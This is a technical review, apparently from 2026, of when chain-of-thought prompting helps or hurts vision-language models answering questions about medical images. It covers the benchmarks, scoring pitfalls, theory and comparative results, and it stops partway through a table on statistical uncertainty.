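# Chain-of-thought prompting in medical image diagnosis: when reasoning text helps vision-language models and when it does not

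## What step-by-step prompting asks of a model that reads medical images

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting tells a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. Researchers developed it for arithmetic and logic problems, where it can raise accuracy several-fold. They have since applied it to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, and then to medicine. A user supplies a chest radiograph, a CT slice or a stained tissue section, asks a question about it and tells the model to reason step by step. Researchers usually compare this with direct answering, in which the user asks for only the final answer. On medical images, CoT prompting is often less accurate than direct answering.

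### From pixels to an answer

Recent vision-language models typically have three parts: a vision encoder, a mapping network (often called the projection layer) and a language model (*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions for Google's Gemma 3. Its encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An averaging step then merges the lists of neighbouring patches until a 16 by 16 grid remains, and these 256 lists are the visual tokens. The projection layer then multiplies each visual token by a matrix of learned weights to make it the same length as the lists the language model uses for words.

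Each visual token in Gemma 3 covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A faint nodule or a hairline fracture may fill only a small part of one square. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the encoder or the averaging loses a finding, later reasoning cannot recover it from the image.

The visual tokens and the words of the question enter the language model as one sequence. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token here being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one and adds it to the sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this as ordinary text generation with the visual tokens as an extra condition. If v stands for the visual tokens, x for the question with its instruction, and y₁ to yₙ for the output, then

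p(y₁, …, yₙ | v, x) = p(y₁ | v, x) × p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Under direct answering, the model outputs a word or two, and the probability of that output depends almost entirely on v and x. Under CoT prompting, the answer comes after perhaps a hundred or more tokens of reasoning, and its probability also depends on all of those tokens. The weights, the image and the visual tokens are the same in both cases. The language model can draw on the visual tokens at every step, but in this plain form of CoT prompting the encoder processes the image only once.

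### One radiograph, two instructions

The instructions are short. For direct answering, *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Its chain-of-thought prompt was "Please reason step by step", with a request to put the final answer in a marked box where software can find it.

Take a frontal chest radiograph and the question of whether it shows a pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Both of the following outputs are invented. With direct answering, the model writes:

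> Yes.

With CoT prompting, it writes:

> This is a frontal chest radiograph. The right costophrenic angle is sharp. The left costophrenic angle is blunted, and a hazy density with a curved upper edge covers the base of the left lung. This pattern fits fluid in the pleural space. Final answer: yes.

The costophrenic angle is the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and fluid collects there first when a patient stands. The longer output gives a radiologist several claims to check against the film instead of one. But the model generates the word "blunted" as it does any other token. If it had written "sharp" for the left side as well, it would probably have answered "no".

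### Where the method came from, and why medicine wanted it

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked solutions before each new problem so that the model would imitate the working as well as the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tested. On problems that needed only one step, the gain was tiny or negative. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the worked solutions with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one arithmetic set but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a set of commonsense questions. Wu and colleagues used this second kind of prompt, without worked solutions, for medical images.

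People who brought chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting into medicine hoped for better answers and for reasons that a doctor could check. The second hope drew on Wei and colleagues, who had described the written steps as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open problem. The format also resembles clinical work. Before building the *M3CoTBench* benchmark, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed clinicians, radiologists and sonographers from five hospitals. Most described a fixed order: identify the type of image, look for the key features, draw the main conclusion, then think about causes or treatment. Some, however, said that they may start with an intuitive hypothesis and then inspect the features to verify it, which is a different order from the one a CoT prompt asks for.

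### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from medical visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a medical image. Five benchmarks appear repeatedly in this research.

| Benchmark | Images | Questions | Image types | Question format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 315 | 3,515 | CT, MRI and X-ray of head, chest and abdomen | Closed-ended and open-ended |
| SLAKE | 642 | 14,028, in English and Chinese | CT, MRI and X-ray of five body regions | Closed-ended and open-ended |
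| PathVQA | 4,998 | 32,799 | Pathology | Half yes/no, half open-ended |
| PMC-VQA | 149,075 | 226,946 | Figures from journal articles, about 80% radiology | Four options, or free text |
| OmniMedVQA | 118,010 | 127,995 | 12 types, from X-ray to microscopy | Two to four options |

Clinicians wrote the questions in the two smallest benchmarks. For VQA-RAD, Lau, Gayen and colleagues asked 15 clinical trainees to write what they would ask a colleague about a film (*A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, 2018). Of the 3,515 questions, 733 are rewordings and another 1,267 are versions fitted to templates, so the total overstates their variety. The official split also leaks data between the training and test questions. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this by using a different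 split. The leak matters most for models trained on the benchmark.

Unlike the other four datasets, *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan et al., 2021) includes physicians' outlines of organs and diseases on every image, with masks and bounding boxes. A researcher can use these to show a model where the region of interest is or to test whether the model can find it. However, relatively few of the questions are diagnostic. Of the 2,070 test questions in the two languages, 221 concern abnormalities, while many of the rest ask which organ is visible, where something is or what kind of scan it is.

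For *PathVQA*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used software to turn captions from two textbooks and an online teaching library into questions by grammatical rules, then proofread the results. One caption sentence about scars that fade after a year of abstinence became "When are most scars gone?", which no image can answer. For *PathOPEN*, Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a filtered portion of PathVQA to five pathologists, who marked 17 of 50 yes/no items as impossible to score and did the same in about 17 to 18% of their ratings of open-ended answers. The exact shares are uncertain because only one pathologist rated each item and the team was presenting its own dataset as the better one. Still, when a pathologist cannot make sense of a question, a model's right or wrong answer is little evidence about either prompt.

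Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-VQA*, also began from captions, but had ChatGPT write the questions and answer options. They then removed every question that a text-only model could usually answer, and checked a test set of 2,000 questions by hand. Without the images, GPT-4 scored 25.7% on that set, about what guessing among four options would give. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OmniMedVQA*, converted the labels of 73 existing image-classification datasets into questions and had GPT-3.5 write the wrong options. About 57% of the questions ask for a diagnosis, and about 15% ask only what kind of image it is.

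### How a response becomes a score

A closed-ended question has a small set of possible answers, such as yes and no or a list of options, while an open-ended question takes free text. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. The closed-ended question is "are regions of the brain infarcted?", with the answer yes. The open-ended question is "what abnormality is seen?", with the reference answer "blind-ending loop of bowel arising from the cecum".

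Closed-ended answers are easier to mark, but guessing scores 50% on balanced yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options. For open-ended answers, the marker has to decide what counts as the same answer. Lau and colleagues did this by hand and gave half a point for "right lung" where the reference was "right upper lobe". Later studies mostly use software. Chen and colleagues' program checks for shared words and synonyms. It accepts a response that contains half the words of a short reference answer, or 30% of the words of a longer one, with a penalty for confusing left and right. They note that no human raters validated these rules.

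Such details can bias a comparison between the two prompts. A longer response is more likely to contain the reference words by accident, unless the program checks only the final answer. A length limit can instead put longer responses at a disadvantage by cutting them off before the answer. Naeem and colleagues tested a pathology model that writes reasoning before it answers. Their software could extract an answer from 12 of 20 responses when the limit was 16 tokens, and from 17 when it was 256. They counted every unreadable response as wrong, as strict scoring requires, but this means a low score partly reflects truncation.

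### The CoT effect

The CoT effect is a model's accuracy with CoT prompting minus its accuracy with direct answering on the same questions, in percentage points. Jiang and colleagues call this difference "impact". For example, if a model answers 300 of the 451 VQA-RAD test questions correctly with direct answering and 290 with CoT prompting (invented counts), its accuracies are 66.5% and 64.3%, and the CoT effect is −2.2 points.

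That figure is a net result. The ten lost answers might come from 25 questions that CoT prompting changed from wrong to right and 35 that it changed from right to wrong. If b is the first number, c the second and n the total number of questions, the effect is (b − c)/n and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n, or 1.7 points here. A difference of −2.2 points could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger because 151 of the 451 questions are paraphrases of others in the set, and the formula treats them all as independent. Small effects on VQA-RAD deserve little weight until they recur across models or benchmarks. The comparison also assumes that a model prompted for a direct answer doesn't reason first, which is false for models that reason without being asked.

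Even a well-measured CoT effect shows only whether the instruction improves accuracy, not whether the written reasoning is true. A model can reach a correct answer through false reasoning more easily in medicine than in arithmetic. When Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions that had reached the right number, the working was sound in 48, since it is hard to get a number right by luck. A false description of a radiograph will lead to the right yes or no about half the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore scored the steps themselves against reference steps that medical experts had reviewed. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, and GPT-5 had similar step scores, 57.6 and 55.1 out of 100, but their accuracies under CoT prompting were 42.1% and 58.3%. GPT-5 often skipped the steps and went straight to an answer, which lowered its step score but not its accuracy. Even true steps may be unfaithful, meaning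 that they may not reflect what produced the answer.

Benchmark scores cannot establish whether the reasoning text helps the person who reads it. In the invented example above, a radiologist who reads that the left angle is blunted can look at that corner and disagree, but a hurried reader might find the sentence convincing and not look. To find out which happens more often, researchers have to give the outputs to clinicians and record their decisions with and without the reasoning. They also have to account for the longer response time. Jiang and colleagues found that CoT prompting made one general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B, take about 94 times as long to respond.

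## Theory: how written reasoning can correct or compound a misread image

CoT prompting can raise accuracy because it lets a transformer, the type of network inside these language models, perform more operations in sequence. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many operations the network can perform one after another in a single pass. A model that must answer in one word has only one pass to work out the answer. If it writes intermediate steps first, it makes a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the text that earlier passes produced.

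In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which contains whatever AND, OR and NOT gates can compute in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided the lists of numbers that represent their tokens grow slightly with the length of the input. One problem outside AC⁰ is tracking the order of five cups through a long series of rearrangements.

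The same team trained small transformers on four artificial tasks. Modular addition, which suits parallel computation, needed very few layers. The other three (combining permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits) seem to require serial work. On these, networks without written steps needed a great many layers or failed altogether, while networks with written steps succeeded once they had a small minimum number of layers. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, but one that grows in proportion to the input length adds substantial power on sequential problems.

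These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. They don't establish that training finds those weights or that written steps help with questions that need few serial steps. "Is there a pleural effusion?" is probably such a question. "Which drug should this patient avoid?" takes more steps, because the model has to name the finding, infer its cause, recall the usual treatment and check that against the patient's other conditions. Writing can also help with the second question because, once the output contains the words "pleural effusion", the model can draw on whatever its training text associated with that phrase. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they gave models several images at once. The models tended to describe each image in turn and then reason over the descriptions.

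Even so, written steps cannot recover a finding that the encoder has lost.

### From image to words to answer

Wu and colleagues explain the losses by dividing CoT output on a medical image into three stages. Their point of comparison is direct answering, in which the probability of an answer A is

P(A | v, x)

As before, v is the visual tokens and x the question with its instruction; the bar means "given". The first stage of CoT output joins the image and the question into one sequence, H:

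H = [v ; E(x)]

E(x) is the question after the model has turned each of its tokens into a list of numbers, and the semicolon means that one part follows the other. In the second stage, the model puts the image into words. If c₁ to cₖ are the tokens of that description, then

P(c₁, …, cₖ | H) = P(c₁ | H) × P(c₂ | H, c₁) × … × P(cₖ | H, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

In the third stage, the model reasons from the description to an answer, which adds the tokens cₖ₊₁ to cₘ:

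P(cₖ₊₁, …, cₘ | H, c₁, …, cₖ) = P(cₖ₊₁ | H, c₁, …, cₖ) × … × P(cₘ | H, c₁, …, cₘ₋₁)

According to Wu and colleagues, medical failures typically occur in the second stage. The findings are subtle and the vocabulary is specialised, so the description may be coarse, ambiguous or wrong. Every factor in the third formula is conditioned on that description, so the reasoning can drift further from the image as it builds on the error.

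But every factor is also conditioned on H, so the description is not a strict bottleneck. If it were, H would drop out of the third formula and the model would reason from its own words alone. Because the visual tokens are still available, the model could in principle override a bad description. A misreading spoils the answer only if the later steps rely more on the text than on the image. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention moved from the visual tokens to the generated text as outputs grew longer, and Jin and colleagues measured a similar shift. The formulas are compatible with this shift but don't imply it.

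Putting an image into words also discards uncertainty. Suppose a model looking at the left costophrenic angle assigns a 55% probability to "blunted" and 45% to "sharp". It writes one of the two words, and that word doesn't show how close the choice was. Direct answering doesn't force this choice, so the network can carry the uncertainty through its layers and combine it with other weak cues. The model could write "possibly blunted" instead, but that phrase covers anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

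Real outputs don't follow the three stages so neatly. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of general rather than medical images, treats visual reasoning as a mixture in which descriptions and inferences alternate. This gives the model a chance to correct itself. If it writes that the left angle is sharp and then describes a density with a curved upper edge at the base of the same lung, the two statements conflict, and a later step may revise the first. The model can also correct itself after describing an organ that the scan could not contain. Whether models do this often enough to matter is an empirical question, but a small calculation gives an idea of how often they would need to.

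### A break-even calculation

Accuracy under CoT prompting is an average over all the descriptions the model might write. Divide them into right and wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the description is right, a the accuracy when it is right, and b the accuracy when it is wrong. Then

CoT accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

In an invented example, CoT prompting has accuracy a = 0.90 when the model describes the image correctly and b = 0.15 when it doesn't, while direct answering scores 0.70 overall. If the model describes 70% of the images correctly, CoT prompting scores 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.675, which is worse than direct answering. If it describes 90% correctly, CoT prompting scores 0.825, which is better. The two prompts score the same when the share of images described correctly is p = (0.70 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or about 0.73.

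The value of b is lower than the 0.25 that guessing would score on four options, because a wrong description tends to point to a particular wrong option. On yes/no questions, b could be closer to 0.50, and the break-even point would then fall to p = 0.50. Self-correction also raises b. At p = 0.70, CoT prompting would match direct answering if the model corrected only one misreading in nine and then reasoned as well as it does from a correct description.

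This sum holds direct accuracy at 0.70 while p rises, which is unrealistic. An image that is easier to describe is also easier to answer a question about directly. To allow for this, take the same two groups of questions, those on which the model's description was right and those on which it was wrong, and look up the direct answers too. Call the direct accuracy in the two groups a′ and b′. The difference between the prompts becomes

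CoT effect = p·(a − a′) − (1 − p)·(b′ − b)

The first term is what reasoning adds when the model has read the image correctly. The second is what a written misreading costs compared with an unwritten one. With a′ = 0.85 and b′ = 0.35, direct accuracy is again 0.70 at p = 0.70, but it now rises with p:

| p | CoT accuracy | Direct accuracy, held fixed | Direct accuracy, rising with p |
|---|---|---|---|
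| 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

The break-even point moves from 0.73 to 0.80, and the gain at p = 0.90 shrinks from 12.5 points to 2.5. A sharper image or a better encoder may therefore improve both scores a lot but barely change the gap between them.

The second version of the formula also predicts how the effect of CoT prompting depends on the task. When a question only asks what is in the image, a correct reading is more or less the answer. Reasoning adds nothing, so a and a′ are about equal, and CoT prompting should lower accuracy because of written misreadings. When many inferences separate the reading from the answer, a model that answers directly will often fail even after a correct reading. The gap between a and a′ is then large, and CoT prompting should raise accuracy unless misreadings are very common. Many questions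 in the medical benchmarks only ask what is in the image, which would fit the lower averages Wu and colleagues found under CoT prompting. General images offer a cleaner test because researchers can choose both tasks that need little inference and tasks that need a lot.

### Looking and inferring outside medicine

Jin and colleagues ran 14 vision-language models, none of them trained to reason at length, on 12 tasks with both prompts. They classed six tasks as perception and six as reasoning. The models ranged from the small Gemma-3-4B to GPT-4.1. They report average effects for six of the tasks:

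| Task | What the model has to do | Questions | Mean CoT effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Count the items in a synthetic scene | 200 | −4.8 |
| Visual grounding | Give a bounding box for a described object | 300 | −4.6 |
| Knowledge questions | Combine a photograph with a fact about the world | 200 | −3.3 |
| Science | Answer college-level questions with figures | 200 | +2.9 |
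| Several images | Compare or combine images | 200 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems with diagrams | 200 | +6.1 |

The signs mostly match the prediction. One of their counting examples illustrates the mechanism. Given a scene with nine objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B under CoT prompting wrote a numbered list of only seven, from a purple bicycle to a small blue car. It counted the list correctly and so answered seven.

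The results on knowledge questions fit less well. If written steps help a model combine what it sees with what it knows, performance on these questions should have improved. In one of them, the model had to recognise that a photograph showed tennis and then choose John McEnroe from four sportsmen. The theory of serial computation gives no reason to expect writing to help with recalling a single fact like this. The loss in performance matters for medicine because many clinical questions also require recognising a finding and then recalling one fact about it.

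On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, CoT prompting tended to help larger models and often hurt smaller ones. Larger models presumably make fewer mistakes in their inferences, which raises *a*. But CoT prompting can still hurt a larger model. GPT-4o answered one number puzzle correctly when asked directly. With CoT prompting, it tried sums of opposite pairs, sums of three and averages, arrived at 6, which was not among the options, and then answered 8.

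Jin and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into sub-questions to find out which part held models back. Some sub-questions required the image, and others required only reasoning from visual facts already extracted. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual sub-questions, and across models, the visual scores tracked success on the whole problem more closely than the textual scores did. Another model wrote the sub-questions, but a manual check found 93.0% of the mathematical ones and 88.5% of the logical ones sound, so poor questions are unlikely to explain the gap. Even in tasks where CoT prompting helps, then, reading the image seems to limit these models more than reasoning does.

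The individual effects should be interpreted cautiously. If the two prompts gave different results on 15% of 200 questions, the standard error for one model would be about 2.7 points. Averaging over 14 models reduces the noise, but all 14 answered the same questions, so an unrepresentative sample would affect them all. Most tasks also came from a single dataset, so the effect of task type cannot be separated from the effects of answer format and image style. In visual grounding, both prompts asked for an option letter as well as box coordinates, apparently because of a copying error, and these contradictory instructions may reduce a model's accuracy more when it reasons about them at length.

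*MME-CoT* tests perception and reasoning separately, with 293 perception questions and 837 reasoning questions, and excludes questions that need specialist knowledge. Five of the 14 models wrote out reasoning even when the prompt demanded a direct answer, so comparisons between their direct and CoT results mean little. Among the other nine, CoT prompting lowered perception accuracy in seven, by as much as 6.8 points for InternVL2.5-8B, and raised it by 0.3 points in two. Reasoning accuracy rose in five models and fell in four, and the largest gain was 5.1 points, for GPT-4o. On average, the nine models lost 3.0 points on perception and gained 0.1 points on reasoning.

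The loss on perception agrees with Jin and colleagues, but the gain on reasoning almost disappears. Weaker models account for much of the difference. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 4.8 points on the reasoning questions, while the 72-billion-parameter version gained 2.4. Part of the contrast between the two kinds of question also comes from how the benchmark was sorted. Jiang and colleagues (2025) first checked whether GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B did better on each subcategory with CoT prompting, and called it reasoning-dominant if they did. Experts then reviewed each question and made the final decision. A benchmark sorted this way will tend to show that CoT prompting suits reasoning, so it is especially striking that Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the two models used for the sorting, still lost on the reasoning questions.

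### Tasks where people do worse by putting things into words

People can also do worse after describing what they see. In a well-known psychological experiment, participants who described a face in words became worse at recognising it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used such findings to predict that CoT prompting would fail on tasks where deliberation harms people's performance and the cause of that harm also applies to models. They argue that face recognition meets both conditions because language is too coarse to capture what distinguishes one face from another.

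Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of all six vision-language models tested on a face-matching task where guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o dropped from 64.0% to 51.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0% to 54.6% and Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was nearly perfect when answering directly, lost only 3 percentage points. The two InternVL2 models scored below chance with both prompts, often because they answered that all the images showed the same person, so their small drops are weak evidence.

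This is the closest non-medical parallel to the second stage of the decomposition. The human participants had to match their description against a memory, whereas the models had all the pictures in their input while they reasoned. The models' accuracy still fell, as one would expect if the later steps relied on the words. Much of what a pathologist or radiologist recognises, such as the texture of a lung or the look of a cell nucleus, may be as hard to put into words as a face. That is an extrapolation, however, and medicine has long been building a vocabulary for such appearances, while there is no standard one for faces.

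The human effect also depends on timing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports on a large replication that found only a fraction of the original effect when participants gave their description immediately after the video, but close to the full effect with the original timing. A model writes its description with the image still in its input, which is closer to the condition where people lost little. The drops in the models therefore have to be judged as evidence without support from the human effect.

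Liu and colleagues found losses on some visual tasks, but not on one that asked models to judge how much water to add to a cup so that it would spill at the same angle as another. People do this better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. With written reasoning, none of the five models' accuracies changed by a statistically significant amount. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have no experience of movement to draw on, so reasoning in words did not replace a better method. But with only 100 problems and accuracies of 31% to 42% on four options, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

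### Losses without any image

Some of the largest losses from CoT prompting in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* were on tasks that did not involve vision. When GPT-4o had to learn a hidden pattern from examples, CoT prompting lowered its accuracy from 94.0% with direct answering to 62.5%. In another task, models had to learn labels for ten vehicles. A tempting rule held for 80% of the vehicles, but only colour identified each one uniquely. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list with direct answering and 12.5 with CoT prompting, probably because it kept returning to the rule in its written reasoning.

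CoT prompting can also lower accuracy on text-only medical questions, where there is no image to misread. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Accuracy was 47.6% with direct answering and 41.9% with CoT prompting, a CoT effect of −5.7 points. CoT prompting turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, which gives a standard error of about 0.85 points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

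The marking might explain some of it. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited outputs to 256 tokens, and their software took the first valid letter it found as the answer. In the first failure they print, the question describes a white patch in a baby's mouth, and the right answer is D, candidiasis. The model began with "A) Tuberculosis", which it called rare in children, moved on to B, and ran out of tokens before it reached D. The software recorded A. It also recorded A for the two longer failures in their appendix. CoT prompting raised the share of A answers from 45.9% to 52.3%, although A was correct for 32.2% of the questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that the software failed to find a letter in only 2.1% of the CoT outputs, but that figure doesn't include outputs in which it found the wrong letter.

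The result also depends on the rest of the prompt. Removing the instructions from the direct prompt lowered the score by 4.6 points, almost as much as CoT prompting did. When the researchers put three solved examples before each question, CoT prompting scored 40.8% and direct answering 35.7%. The experiment is good evidence that CoT prompting can lower a medical model's measured score even when there is no image, but weaker evidence that the reasoning itself caused the drop.

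Research on reasoning in text gives other grounds for expecting such losses. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews, is that errors accumulate from step to step. If each step is right 95% of the time and the model never repairs a mistake, a five-step chain is entirely right 77% of the time and a ten-step chain 60%. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead proposes a limit on attention, in which the model becomes less able to attend to earlier material as the text grows. Either process would also affect reasoning about a medical image, adding to any errors from misreading it.

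Such losses lower a, the accuracy after a correct reading, in the formula for the CoT effect. If a falls below a′, both terms are negative, and CoT prompting lowers accuracy even for a model that reads every image perfectly. Better vision could then narrow the gap but never reverse it. Giving the model a correct description of the image, as Wu and colleagues tried to do, can therefore help distinguish the visual account from the textual one. Any loss that remains when the description is correct and complete must come from the reasoning.

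## Benchmark comparisons on the same images and questions

Three teams have measured how CoT prompting affects accuracy on medical images on a fairly large scale, changing only the prompt. Accuracy fell in most of their comparisons, by a fraction of a point to more than 20 points, and rose in a few.

Wu and colleagues ran seven models on the five benchmarks described earlier and averaged the results of three runs. They allowed each response up to 8,192 tokens, so few chains of reasoning should have been cut off. The table gives the CoT effects in percentage points. Closed models are those whose developers do not release the weights.

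| Model | Kind | Mean direct accuracy (%) | PathVQA | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | PMC-VQA | OmniMedVQA | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-fast | Closed | 58.4 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open | 62.4 | −0.3 | −5.8 | −2.2 | −4.4 | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 50.5 | −0.9 | −2.8 | −4.7 | −5.6 | −7.3 | −4.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | Open | 63.2 | +0.1 | −5.3 | −12.5 | −3.4 | −3.8 | −5.0 |
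| Gemini-3-Flash | Closed | 72.1 | −3.4 | −2.6 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −1.0 | −5.1 |
| Lingshu-7B | Medical | 70.4 | −3.6 | −6.2 | −7.3 | −6.7 | −18.7 | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Medical | 76.4 | −23.3 | −24.1 | −11.8 | −7.6 | −4.9 | −14.3 |

CoT prompting lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 model-benchmark pairs, and the one gain was 0.08 points. The mean change was −6.0 points and the median was −4.2, because Hulu-Med-7B pulls the mean down. The size of the drop can differ widely even between similar models. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B are about the same size and scored within 3.5 points of each other on every benchmark when they answered directly. With CoT prompting, one lost 2.2 points on VQA-RAD and the other lost 12.5.

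Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL on five benchmarks with no medical content, where CoT prompting raised its accuracy. They conclude that medical images are the problem, but the general and medical benchmarks also differ in their questions. Three of the general benchmarks (ScienceQA, AI2D and MathVista) consist of science questions, diagrams and mathematics with figures. These call for more inference than most medical benchmark questions, so theory predicts gains there whatever the images show.

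Other models also lose accuracy on ordinary images. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), CoT prompting lowered accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of fine-grained vision, from 70.8% to 67.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 61.8% to 59.8% for InternVL3.5-4B. CV-Bench was also one of the five general benchmarks on which Qwen3-VL gained. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-4B both lost about 4 points on reading values from charts and less than 1 point on questions about synthetic scenes.

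### New questions, and the cost in time

Jiang and colleagues built *M3CoTBench* to cover more of a clinician's work than older benchmarks do. It has one question for each of 1,079 images, which come from 55 public datasets and cover 24 types of examination, from CT and ultrasound to bronchoscopy and blood smears. Its 13 tasks range from naming the type of examination and counting cells to grading a disease, finding its cause and choosing a treatment. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from the datasets' own labels. Three models then answered each question independently, and a doctor ruled on every disagreement before reviewing the whole set.

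The direct prompt was "Please directly provide the final answer without any additional output." The CoT prompt asked for a step-by-step answer with all the intermediate reasoning and the final answer at the end. Here are all 18 models, ordered by CoT effect, with the average time each took per question:

| Model | Kind | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT effect | Seconds, direct | Seconds, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
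| Qwen3-VL-Thinking-8B | Open | 48.3 | 52.8 | +4.5 | 35.0 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking-30B | Open | 52.0 | 55.5 | +3.5 | 104.0 | 120.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 56.8 | 58.1 | +1.3 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Medical | 29.4 | 29.3 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 60.2 | 60.1 | −0.1 | 14.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 51.3 | 51.1 | −0.3 | 4.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 58.8 | 58.3 | −0.5 | 24.3 | 26.6 |
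| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 46.1 | 45.5 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 61.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | Medical | 43.3 | 41.3 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 30.8 |
| HealthGPT-3.8B | Medical | 44.1 | 42.0 | −2.1 | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Open | 56.8 | 53.6 | −3.2 | 0.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct-30B | Open | 54.6 | 51.4 | −3.2 | 1.7 | 60.3 |
| LLaVA-CoT-11B | Open | 40.1 | 36.8 | −3.4 | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B | Open | 51.3 | 46.6 | −4.7 | 0.5 | 49.1 |
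| InternVL3.5-30B | Open | 63.8 | 57.7 | −6.2 | 4.0 | 66.9 |
| Lingshu-32B | Medical | 51.8 | 45.0 | −6.9 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Medical | 41.9 | 34.9 | −7.0 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Lingshu-7B | Medical | 50.0 | 42.1 | −7.9 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy for 15 of the 18 models and raised it for three, with an average effect of −2.2 points. Wu and colleagues also tested two of these models and found similar losses. Lingshu-7B lost 8.5 points in their study and 7.9 in this one, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct lost 3.3 and 4.7. The two teams used different prompts and mostly different questions, so this agreement is good evidence that the losses don't come from a quirk of one benchmark.

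The prompt can also change which model scores highest. With direct answering, InternVL3.5-30B, which anyone can download, had the highest score across all 18 models and both prompts. With CoT prompting, it scored lower than GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B, the 94-fold slowdown means that running the whole benchmark one question at a time takes about nine minutes with direct answering and nearly 15 hours with CoT prompting. The ratio is so large partly because the model's direct answers take only half a second. With CoT prompting, three other models also needed about a minute per question. LLaVA-CoT's slowdown is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues give it as 1.56-fold in their main results, but their average times of 0.70 and 7.78 seconds imply about 11-fold.

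### How much chance could explain

With about 1,000 questions, a difference of 2 or 3 points can easily be noise. The standard error, √(b + c)/n, depends on how many answers CoT prompting corrected (b) and spoiled (c). Jiang and colleagues report only the net difference, so b + c has to come from an assumption about how often the two prompts led to different marks. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's text-only experiment, the share was 30%. For *M3CoTBench*, three assumed shares give the following:

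| Share of questions whose mark changed | b + c | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Models outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 162 | 1.2 | ±2.3 | 10 of 18 |
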